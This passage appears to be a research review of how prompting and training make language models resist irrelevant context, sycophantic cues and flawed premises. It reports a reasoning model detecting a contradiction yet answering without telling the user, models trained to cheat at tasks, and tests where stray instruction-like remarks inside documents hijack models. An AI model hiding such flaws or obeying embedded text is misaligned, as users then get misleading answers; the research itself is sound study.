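Greater ability helps most when a model can work out the answer without the irrelevant material. In a follow-up experiment, Jhang gave four smaller models the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success, which is the same in both versions. When the models answered directly, their answers differed between versions by 9.2 points on average. When they worked through the arithmetic, the difference disappeared.

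But a model that can calculate well may still misjudge which information to use. All six of Jhang's original configurations, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, were almost perfect at combining a base rate with a test result. Yet Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b raised their hindsight estimates by about 50 points when they weren't told to ignore the outcome.

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports a similar gap. OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 problems in one category on all five attempts, but it also gave solutions to 29 percent of problems that made no sense. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports the gap in a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which solved at least 18 of 20 valid problems but rejected no more than 5 of 20 flawed ones.

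When there is no correct answer to calculate, a stronger model may even respond more to irrelevant material. Zheng and colleagues tested models on workplace choices, and reports of failures elsewhere had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol than on five open-weight models. This may be because a more capable model is better at finding some connection between the report and the choice. A developer who switches to a stronger model can expect fewer arithmetic mistakes from stray numbers, but can't assume that irrelevant evidence will affect its judgements less.

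## Prompting and training compared on the same tests

Instructions and training have mostly been tested in separate experiments. For example, Shi and colleagues tested an instruction on arithmetic problems containing irrelevant sentences, while Chua and colleagues tested consistency training against a user's suggestions. The training had a larger effect, but this doesn't show that it works better, because the two studies used different models, irrelevant material and measures. A fair comparison has to test both methods on the same model, with the same questions and distractors.

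Few researchers have compared prompting and training on the same tests. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for natural-sounding additions to multiple-choice questions that left the right answer unchanged but made a model fail. The additions lowered accuracy by about 45 percent on average across four sets of questions. Changing the prompt helped little, but fine-tuning aimed at the problem made models much more robust. The training methods included direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Because the models answered correctly without the additions, the researchers conclude that they had the knowledge to answer but lacked the ability to ignore the additions.

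### Eleven datasets with irrelevant text added

The fullest comparison uses Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. The datasets cover answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, social bias and self-preservation, and tool use in airline and retail customer service. Lee and colleagues posed each question both by itself and with a distractor: a random document, a random chat history or a misleading lookalike passage. On all but one dataset, most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

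In one question, a lawyer and a bartender talk about how they ended up in their jobs, and a model has to say who did very well in high school. The correct option is "Cannot answer", which the model chose when it saw the question alone. After reading an unrelated document, it reasoned that the lawyer had probably been the better student and chose the lawyer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5 with a random chat history. It fell less with a random document and more with a misleading passage. Misleading passages lowered its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that draw on several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

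Lee and colleagues then tried to make three smaller open-weight models more robust. They built a training dataset called NoisyInstruct, which covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation and other tasks. Some examples contain only a question and its answer, while others add a distractor, a hint or both. A hint is a passage that helps without giving the answer away. For a problem about two lines that touch a parabola, the hint gives a way to find the sum of their slopes without working out either slope.

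These are the average scores of two of the models with misleading passages:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers and useful passage | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Prompting made almost no difference. Supervised fine-tuning cut each model's score by about a third, and both models scored lower on all 11 datasets. Reinforcement learning clearly helped the smaller model but added less than 3 points to the larger one's score.

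Lee and colleagues blame the damage from supervised fine-tuning on forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The source of the answers may also have contributed, since they came from an existing NVIDIA dataset rather than from the models being trained. Irpan and colleagues had seen accuracy fall when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on another model's answers.

### Rewarding the model for finding what is useful

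Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives zero reward both to a model that lacks the knowledge to answer and to one that has the knowledge but follows the distractor. It also gives full reward to a model that ignores the context and answers correctly from memory, even though that model hasn't learned to tell useful text from useless text.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a Rationale-Aware Reward. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this extract with the real hint and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

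The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes three attempts and gets all three wrong. If only the answer counts, all three score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If one attempt quoted the hint and the other two quoted the distractor, the extra reward for quoting the hint changes the scores to 1, 0 and 0, so the model can learn where to look before it can solve the problem.

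The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily during this training. The extra reward also gave the best average for all three models with every kind of distractor. But supervised fine-tuning had also trained models to write out the useful passage, and it did harm. Practice at quoting the right text therefore can't explain the gain by itself, and it probably matters that the model learned from its own attempts.

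A similar reward had less effect on distractor use in *LongR* (2026), where a model earned extra reward for consulting a long document. In tests with a fact hidden in a long text, the extra reward didn't make the model quote indiscriminately, but the model used distractors about as often as one rewarded only for its answers.

### How far to trust the comparison

In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues used Corpus-in-Context prompting, which helps a model find and use information in a large collection of documents. This suits tasks where the documents contain the answer, but a random document placed before a mathematics problem contains nothing the model needs. The method also doesn't warn the model about irrelevant text, so the result is weak evidence about whether telling a model to ignore such text works. Other prompts may do better. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports that a method designed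 for disturbed prompts raised accuracy by an average of 16.1 percent over other methods when the prompts contained distractors.

The averages also need care because they are harmonic means, which give low scores much more weight than ordinary averages do. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. This matters most for the third model, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Prompting raised its average with misleading passages from 6.3 to 14.4, but almost all of that increase came from the retail task, where the score rose from 0.8 to 3.5. That change alone would have raised the average to 14.1.

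For the two Qwen models, ordinary averages lead to much the same conclusions. Qwen3-4B scores 34.4 with no intervention, 35.5 with prompting, 25.2 with supervised fine-tuning, 40.8 with rewards for answers and 42.9 with both rewards. For Qwen3-30B, prompting (50.9) and rewards for answers (50.8) barely improve on the score of 50.3 with no intervention. Only the combination of rewards, at 52.7, does much better.

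The smaller model's starting scores are a more serious problem. With misleading passages and no remedy, Qwen3-4B scored 20.8 percent on a four-option science test, where guessing would give about 25. In the benchmark's main results, Lee and colleagues report a score of 60.7 for what they describe as the same model, on the same test with the same kind of passage. Its overall average in those results was 32.7 without any remedy, almost as high as the 33.4 it reached after the best training in the comparison of remedies. Something in the comparison runs, such as a tighter length limit, may have kept the model from completing its answers. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the correct format, so some of the gain may come from fixing incomplete answers and not from resisting distractors.

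The test also favoured training over prompting, because Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to write the misleading passages for training and for the test. They checked that the questions didn't overlap, but the trained models had practised on the same style of distractor. Training with both rewards also raised scores on clean prompts, so part of the gain is a general improvement.

Finally, averages can hide changes in individual answers, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) also warns. These doubts mostly concern the size of the gains from reinforcement learning. The harm from supervised fine-tuning is much less doubtful, because it was large and appeared in every task for both Qwen models.

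### Reorganising the prompt and reasoning for longer

Lee and colleagues also tried three kinds of context engineering, which means managing what goes into a prompt. One repeatedly rewrites the instructions, another keeps a growing sheet of notes, and the third maintains a structured playbook of strategies. Google's Gemini 3 did the rewriting and note-taking. None made the models noticeably more robust. The methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

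Giving models tools such as a search engine and a calculator raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors. Lee and colleagues think the models relied on whatever their tools returned, then based later steps on early mistakes.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. With misleading passages, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset in this analysis, whereas on clean prompts they were more accurate on some datasets. Models reasoned longer when the distractor was more similar to the question, but not when the distractor was longer, which suggests the extra length partly reflected confusion.

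Whether reasoning helps may depend on the model. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate, edit or otherwise process a document containing three stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task properly and followed none of the remarks. Reasoning lowered the pass rates of ordinary Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised those of the mixture-of-experts versions, which use only part of their network for each token.

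Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66 percent of these tests and the largest passed 38 percent. Su and colleagues think larger models look harder for instructions to follow. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5 percent and didn't weaken the models' ability to follow real instructions.

### Practice with many distractors

Supervised training can work when the examples fit the test closely. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* with GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic problems generated by a program. The program builds a network of quantities that depend on one another, chooses a path through it to the answer, and then adds irrelevant quantities off that path. A problem might ask for the number of one kind of shop in a science park, define it as one more than the number of another kind on an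 arts campus, and also mention shops in several other places. Because the program has the correct path, it can check every step of a model's working.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, on 30,000 problems with worked solutions. They varied how many distractors the training problems contained, then counted how often every step of the model's solution was correct. The training problems had up to 15 steps, so the longer ones in this table were new to the model:

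| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean (%) | Up to 15 steps, distractors (%) | 16 to 22 steps, clean (%) | 16 to 22 steps, distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Moderate number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained them, without lowering accuracy on clean problems of the same length. Training with only a few also helped on problems with distractors, but it lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points and made the model worse at long problems.

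Even the best version solved only 19.9 percent of the long problems without distractors and 18.6 percent of those with them. The low scores were due to the length of the problems, and adding distractors made little further difference, so the results don't show a failure to transfer resistance to distractors. However, this was a fairly easy test of resistance, because the program limits the total size of each network, which left less room for distractors in the long problems.

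Adding a second model that scored each step, and searching for the highest-scoring solution, raised accuracy on the long problems with distractors from 18.6 to 24.2 percent. This method also avoids retraining the model that answers, but the scoring model has to be trained.

The design of the GSM-DC experiments helps explain the contrast with NoisyBench. Every GSM-DC solution follows the same template, and the same program generates the training and test problems. Yang and colleagues tested their trained models only on these problems, so they would not have detected any loss of other abilities.

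### A model that tries to mislead itself

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as a model learns to get past them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, instead had one model play two roles. As the adversary, it writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem both with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is:

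reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If the reasoner succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the adversary's reward is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If the reasoner succeeds only once in eight attempts without the hint, the adversary's reward can't exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gains most by misleading the reasoner on problems the reasoner can otherwise solve. The reasoner earns a reward for correct answers both with and without the hint.

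The hints typically begin with a correct step and then add a false one. They also mislead much stronger models. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy from 78.4 to 73.2 percent.

This training raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints in the prompts by 10.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 9.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2 for Qwen3-30B. A standard form of reinforcement learning with the same training budget raised it by 3.4 to 4.3 points. Learning to reject bad suggestions seems to have made the models better at mathematics in general.

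The effect on other kinds of distractor was smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on three sets of questions with irrelevant text written by Gemini 3 Flash. Training reduced the average drop in accuracy from 10.5 to 8.1. The drop went from 9.4 to 4.9 on general-knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science, but stayed at about 3 on school arithmetic, even though the training had been entirely on mathematics.

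Models that other researchers had trained with helpful hints did no better than the untrained model on this measure, with average drops of 10.5 to 11.2. They may have learned to rely on any hint they received. These models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Misleading hints worked better in training when the model kept writing new ones. When the model wrote a fixed set before training, the hints lowered the success rate by more than 5 points in 8.7 percent of training steps in the first half and 3.9 percent in the second. When it kept writing new hints, that share rose from 18.4 to 20.4 percent. A fixed set written by Gemini 3 Flash also improved accuracy less than the model's new hints did.

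### Labelling what the answer doesn't need

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, changed the form of the solution and tested the change both with and without training. Their models solve Bangla arithmetic problems by writing a graph of the quantities and the operations that connect them. The graph also labels each quantity as a distractor or not. A computer program then calculates the answer. For Elsa and Anna's apples, the graph would contain 5, then 5 + 2 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12. Liz's 4 peaches would be labeled as a distractor, and no operation would use them.

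Al Nazi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on 3,000 problems with graphs written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning on 3,000 more questions. They added no distractors to the training problems, which naturally contained 0.21 each on average, compared with 2.7 in the test problems with distractors. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems, known as MGSM and MSVAMP:

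| Method | MGSM, clean (%) | MGSM, distractors (%) | MSVAMP, clean (%) | MSVAMP, distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step working | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Graph, prompt only | 60.4 | 47.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 |
| Graph, after training | 78.4 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 |

On MSVAMP, just asking for a graph cut the accuracy drop caused by distractors from 23.6 points to 13.1 and slightly raised accuracy on clean problems. Training then raised accuracy both with and without distractors, but the drop was still 12.0 points. On MGSM, the drop was 12.7 points with the prompt alone and 14.4 after training. Most of the extra resistance to distractors therefore came from the prompt, while training mainly made the model better at solving problems with graphs.

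When Al Nazi and colleagues left the distractor labels out of the supervised training, the model's accuracy on MSVAMP with distractors fell from 65.4 to 60.4 percent, while its accuracy on clean problems hardly changed. Training mattered more for the 4-billion-parameter model. Across all the problems, its accuracy without training was 36.2 percent with ordinary working and 33.3 percent when asked for a graph, but training raised its accuracy with graphs to 47.3 percent.

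The effect of training therefore depends on how it is done. Supervised fine-tuning on ready-made answers harmed both Qwen models in NoisyBench, while supervised training with many distractors more than doubled Llama's accuracy on GSM-DC problems that contained them. Before choosing training over a prompt, a developer needs to know what the model will be trained to imitate or rewarded for, and how closely the training data matches the inputs it will receive in use.

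## Whether training teaches a model what is relevant

Suppose training stops a model from going along with "I believe the answer is B". The model may now be better at judging whether a suggestion is right, or it may just give less weight to all such remarks. Tests in which every suggestion is wrong can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model that ignored all suggestions would do perfectly. The difference matters to users who are sometimes right and to developers who want their model to accept corrections.

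Gupta and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training: BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. All four used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion, which was correct for 239 of them. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

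The most direct comparison uses questions that a model gets wrong on the clean prompt both before and after training. To each question, Gupta and colleagues added a cue towards either the correct answer or a wrong answer that the model hadn't chosen by itself. The table shows how often the model chose the cued answer before and after training, when the cue came before the answer options:

| Model and method | Correct cue (%) | Wrong cue (%) |
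|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, attention matching | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, rate matching | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount. But even before training, the models followed correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell them apart, and training didn't give them that ability. These questions are also a hard test, because a model that gets a question wrong has little knowledge to check a suggestion against.

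A second comparison covers all the questions and four positions for the cue. The helpful drop is the fall in how often a correct cue fixes a wrong answer, and the harmful drop is the fall in how often a wrong cue spoils a right one. Gupta and colleagues would call a method selective if the ratio of its helpful drop to its harmful drop were at most 0.5. For ACT on Gemma, the drops were 30.9 and 25.2 points, a ratio of 1.23. Seven of the eight combinations of model and method had ratios between 1.10 and 1.36. The other, BCT on Llama, had a ratio of 3.55, mainly because its harmful drop was only 4.1 points.

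Correct cues had more influence to begin with, so their influence could fall further. As proportions of the original influence, the two drops were about equal, and their ratio ranged from 0.84 to 1.06 across the same seven combinations.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. The suggestions in the training set were right 20 percent of the time, less often than a random guess among four options (25 percent), so ignoring them was the correct behavior to learn from that data. It becomes a mistake when the model is used by people whose suggestions are well informed.

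### Moving the cue

One training question asks for the product of −8 and −4, and the user's remark is "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" This remark could go before the question, between the question and the options, after the options, or at the very end, after the instruction to answer with a letter. Training always put it first. The table shows how much of a wrong cue's influence each method removed at each position:

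| Model and method | Before question (%) | Before options (%) | After options (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, attention matching | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
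| Llama, rate matching | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

A model that had learned that such cues are irrelevant should ignore them anywhere in the prompt. Most of these models ignored them only in the first half, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow a late cue. Late cues are stronger to begin with. The original Gemma followed 49 percent of wrong cues at the start of the prompt and 88 percent at the end. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because among cues of similar original strength, ACT on Llama removed 82 percent of the influence of cues placed before the options and 17 percent of the influence of those placed after. New wordings made much less difference than new positions.

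The exception is rate matching on Llama, which worked fairly well wherever the cue was placed. Much of its apparent success on Gemma comes from the trained model's habit of answering D. Under a stricter count that corrects for such habits, rate matching on Gemma removed only 18 percent of the influence of cues placed after the options and 10 percent for cues at the end, compared with 63 and 51 percent on Llama. Even on Llama, rate matching weakened correct cues as much as wrong ones.

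### The heads that carry the cue

Gupta and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the models. In earlier work, they had found a circuit of a few attention heads through which a cue affects the answer. "Reader" heads attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. The circuit already exists after pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions.

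Gupta and colleagues tested the circuit with activation patching, which copies a model's activity on the clean prompt into its run on the cued prompt. They copied only the activity of the circuit's heads at the position of the answer, whereas Irpan and colleagues had copied whole layers. They used questions that the model got right with the clean prompt and wrong with the cue.

If patching a set of attention heads corrects an answer, the cue's influence on that answer must have depended on those heads. Before training, patching seven heads in Gemma corrected 82 percent of the errors that cues had caused, and patching three heads in Llama corrected 65 percent. After training, patching corrected 84 to 91 percent of the remaining errors in Gemma and 60 to 81 percent in Llama. Patching random heads in the same layers never corrected more than 12 percent.

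So the circuit was still working when a cue reached it. But this test covers only the errors that training failed to fix, and most of those came from kinds of cue absent from the training data. To study the errors that training did fix, the researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original one, a block of layers at a time. For ACT and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three-quarters of the improvement, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8 percent. These methods therefore seem to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the circuit, which remains in place.

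There is no clear sign that the improvement was unusually fragile, although a circuit that remains in place might make it easy to undo. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, every trained model followed the cue more often, but so did the original models, by a similar amount.

The main limitation is that the models are small, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model has more knowledge to judge a suggestion by, but size alone may not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues cite Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna, who trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters towards a target equivalent to BCT's. Those models also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

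### Why the loss favours ignoring the cue

The result follows from how consistency training computes its loss. Each of the four methods compares the model's behaviour with and without the cue, and none of them uses the correct answer. A model that ignores the cue therefore minimises the loss even if its answers are wrong.

Suppose the user suggests the correct answer, B, but the model answers A on the clean prompt. BCT then trains the model to answer A. Gemma was trained toward a wrong answer in this way on 144 of the 239 questions with correct suggestions, and Llama on 114. On the rest, the model's clean answer was usually already correct, so ignoring the cue and following it led to the same answer. The training data therefore did not teach the models to follow a correct cue.

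Pres and colleagues describe resistance to sycophancy as an invariance, which they write as f(g(x)) = f(x). Here x is the question, g adds the user's opinion and f is the model's answer. By this standard, a changed answer is a failure even when the user's opinion improved it. They would add this goal to ordinary training, with a weight λ:

objective = performance on ordinary training + λ × consistency

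But the consistency term still penalizes the model when a correct suggestion fixes an answer it would get wrong on its own, and the penalty grows with λ. The model can satisfy both terms only by also learning to answer the clean prompt correctly.

Consistency training can also increase bad behaviour. In Africa and Mani's experiments with deliberately sycophantic models, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points and lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to sycophancy already present in the models' answers to clean prompts. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no mistaken claim to agree with.

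The effect was also largely confined to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Across the methods tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. In models trained to cheat at their tasks, ACT and BCT reduced the cheating by about 50 points. So the method can strengthen or reduce a fault, depending on the fault and the model.

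### Resisting good reasons

An unsupported suggestion gives a model little to evaluate. Other researchers have tested whether training models to resist pressure also makes them resist arguments and evidence, which are often relevant.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the debate, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models saw only examples of resisting bad persuasion, some saw only examples of accepting good persuasion, and some saw an even mix. In half of the test dialogues, the other speaker argued against a correct answer, and in the other half the speaker argued for one. The table shows how often the models ended up with the right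 answer:

| Training | Llama 8B, bad persuasion (%) | Llama 8B, good persuasion (%) | Llama 70B, bad persuasion (%) | Llama 70B, good persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only to resist persuasion, its resistance to bad persuasion doubled, but it accepted good persuasion only a third as often as before. The same training did not improve the larger model's resistance on average. Results varied widely between runs, and in some the model learned to refuse to answer questions.

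Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar drawback with written evidence. After a model answered a question, they either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", or showed the model a reference note that supported the correct answer. They used preference pairs to train four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, and tested them on four datasets. The training succeeded in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model became worse at using evidence on at least one measure. In the worst case, a Llama model gave in to pressure 33 points less often on fact-checking questions, but used the note to correct its mistakes 54 points less often. The same model improved at both on questions about obscure people and works.

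This drawback may arise because models use some of the same internal parts for both behaviours. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing weights whose removal made sycophantic answers less likely. This also reduced the models' response to reliable sources. In Llama, a reliable source's correct answer lost about half of its influence, measured in log-odds, while a user's wrong answer lost about a third. The result was better in Qwen, where the correct answer lost a quarter of its influence and the wrong answer lost about two-fifths.

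They then chose 1,000 weights again, using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. Between 30 and 39 percent of these were also among the sycophancy weights. Weights chosen for plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy weights by only about 1 percent. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all, so training might be able to separate them.

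### Training on good and bad cues together

The mixed training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues is the best evidence that training can teach selectivity. It made both Llama models better at resisting bad persuasion without making them worse at accepting good persuasion. The researchers could predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer 96 percent of the time, using only the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence didn't improve the prediction. The model had learned to compare suggestions with what it already knew. This is a real form of judgement, but it would be less useful when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability.

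Mixed training doesn't always work so well. When Ma and colleagues also trained models on pressure and evidence together, the two abilities didn't improve together in 7 of 16 cases.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its target answers. In one version, they kept the model's clean answer if it was correct, replaced a wrong answer if the cue was correct, and discarded the other examples. On Gemma, this made the training weaker but not selective. The helpful drop was 24 points and the harmful drop 23, compared with 38 and 30 for ordinary BCT.

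Another version chose its targets as if the cue were right with a fixed probability, such as 80 percent. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60 percent, B 20 percent, and C and D 10 percent each, and the cue points to B. Bayes' rule then raises B to 75 percent, so most targets follow the cue. But the cues in the data were right only 20 percent of the time. This version therefore often trained the model to follow wrong cues, which probably explains why it also failed.

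When training put cues at all four positions, BCT on Gemma removed 93 percent of the influence of a wrong cue at the end of the prompt, up from 18 percent. On Llama, it removed 55 percent, but the figure for cues at the start fell from 72 to 38 percent. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones, so the models had mainly learned to ignore suggestions in more places.

Rewarding correct answers seems more promising. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on claims that were right half the time. After training, wrong claims did little harm but right ones still helped, as they should with a selective remedy. Their model could also reason before answering, so it could check the claim, while the models of Gupta and colleagues had to answer immediately.

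### Learning when a source is reliable enough

A model can also be selective by judging the source. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, built a test with an exact rule for this. A model has evidence that its answer is right with probability p. A second source then gives the opposite answer and states that it is right with probability r. If the two are independent, the odds that the first answer is right become:

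odds = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

The model should change its answer when these odds fall below 1, which happens when r is greater than p. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.75, the odds are 2.33 × 0.33, or 0.78, so it should switch. With p = 0.8 and the same r, the odds are 1.33, so it should keep its answer.

Yang and Yeung first trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of resisting pressure and updating on testimony, without letting the source's reliability affect which answer counted as better. As they gave more weight to updating, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97 percent of the time, but the rate at which it rejected a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85 percent to zero. Before this training, the model had followed the reliable source 67 percent of the time and rejected the unreliable one 52 percent of the time, so the training had removed some of its ability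 to tell them apart.

They then trained the model on examples in which the better answer did depend on p and r. These are the shares of correct decisions about whether to switch:

| Method | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 64 |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 72 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 |
| Preference optimisation | 84 |

After preference optimisation, the model required a more reliable source when its own evidence was stronger, as it should under the rule. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers did no better than guessing, another sign that the form of training matters as much as the data. But the new skill was narrow. Accuracy was 81 percent when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but 43 percent when the prompt described the source as right in "about 3 of 4" cases. The model also relied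 on the source's stated reliability even when a separate record contradicted it, so a source could mislead the model by exaggerating.

### Whether instructions are more selective

An instruction can name the influence a model should resist, so it might seem easier to target than training. Shapira and colleagues tested this with system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. One began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable" and told the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct, but it mentioned no source other than the user.

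Although the prompts named the user, they also made models less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools. The more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce agreement with these sources. The correlation was 0.87 for four leading models and 0.90 for two small open-weight models, though the second figure also includes a method that changes the model's activations. A high correlation doesn't mean that the two fell by equal amounts, so a prompt may still have reduced sycophancy more than useful updating.

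The same instruction also affected the two small models differently. With it, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user 22 percent of the time instead of 57 percent, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 57 to 36 percent. Qwen2.5-7B gave in almost as often as before, and its score still fell by 10 points.

Yang and Yeung's prompt did better because it told Qwen to follow testimony in proportion to its stated reliability, as well as to resist mere pressure and reject unreliable sources. With this prompt, the model followed reliable sources 75 percent of the time instead of 67, rejected the coin-toss source 57 percent of the time instead of 52, and resisted mere pressure 23 percent of the time instead of 16. These gains are small, but the training that disregarded reliability never improved all three. They also depend on the source stating how often it is right, which most users and documents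 don't do.

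## Misleading premises, which must be corrected and not ignored

A model can ignore a distractor, such as Liz's peaches, but ignoring a misleading premise doesn't work because the question depends on it. The model has to notice that the premise is wrong, tell the user, and then answer whatever part of the question still makes sense.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, give the example of a library with 50 books. Half are in English, 10 percent are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but the problem also states that 20 percent are in German. The task is to find how many are in Spanish. In a bad reply, the model counts 25 English and 5 German books and answers 20, without mentioning the second figure for German. In a good reply, it points out that the two figures contradict each other, says it will assume the later one is correct, and answers 15. It could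 also mention that the answer would be 20 with the other figure. Deleting either figure would give a definite answer, but nothing in the problem shows which one to delete.

### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

In another of Li and colleagues' problems, Mariah knits with a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half a skein. A skein has 364 yards, so a quarter is 91 yards, but the problem also gives Mariah's share as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, detected the contradiction and rechecked the problem several times. It then dismissed the quarter as a distractor and answered 364 yards without telling the user about the contradiction. Ignoring the quarter would have been right if it were irrelevant, but the model should have pointed out that the premises conflicted.

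Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, found a similar gap between knowledge and answers in older models. When they asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it answered that they are, even though it correctly answered that tigers don't lay eggs when asked directly. A remedy for this kind of mistake only needs to make the model use knowledge it already has.

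### Telling models to check

Li and colleagues tested whether an instruction can do that. They wrote 1,200 flawed mathematics problems and gave them to 15 models, both with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. Some problems contained contradictory statements, and others came with a partial solution that had a mistake in it. The table shows how often six of the models reported the flaw:

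| Model | No instruction (%) | Told to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |

All 15 models improved by 26 to 70 percentage points. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, telling Codex to ignore irrelevant information had added only about 5 points.

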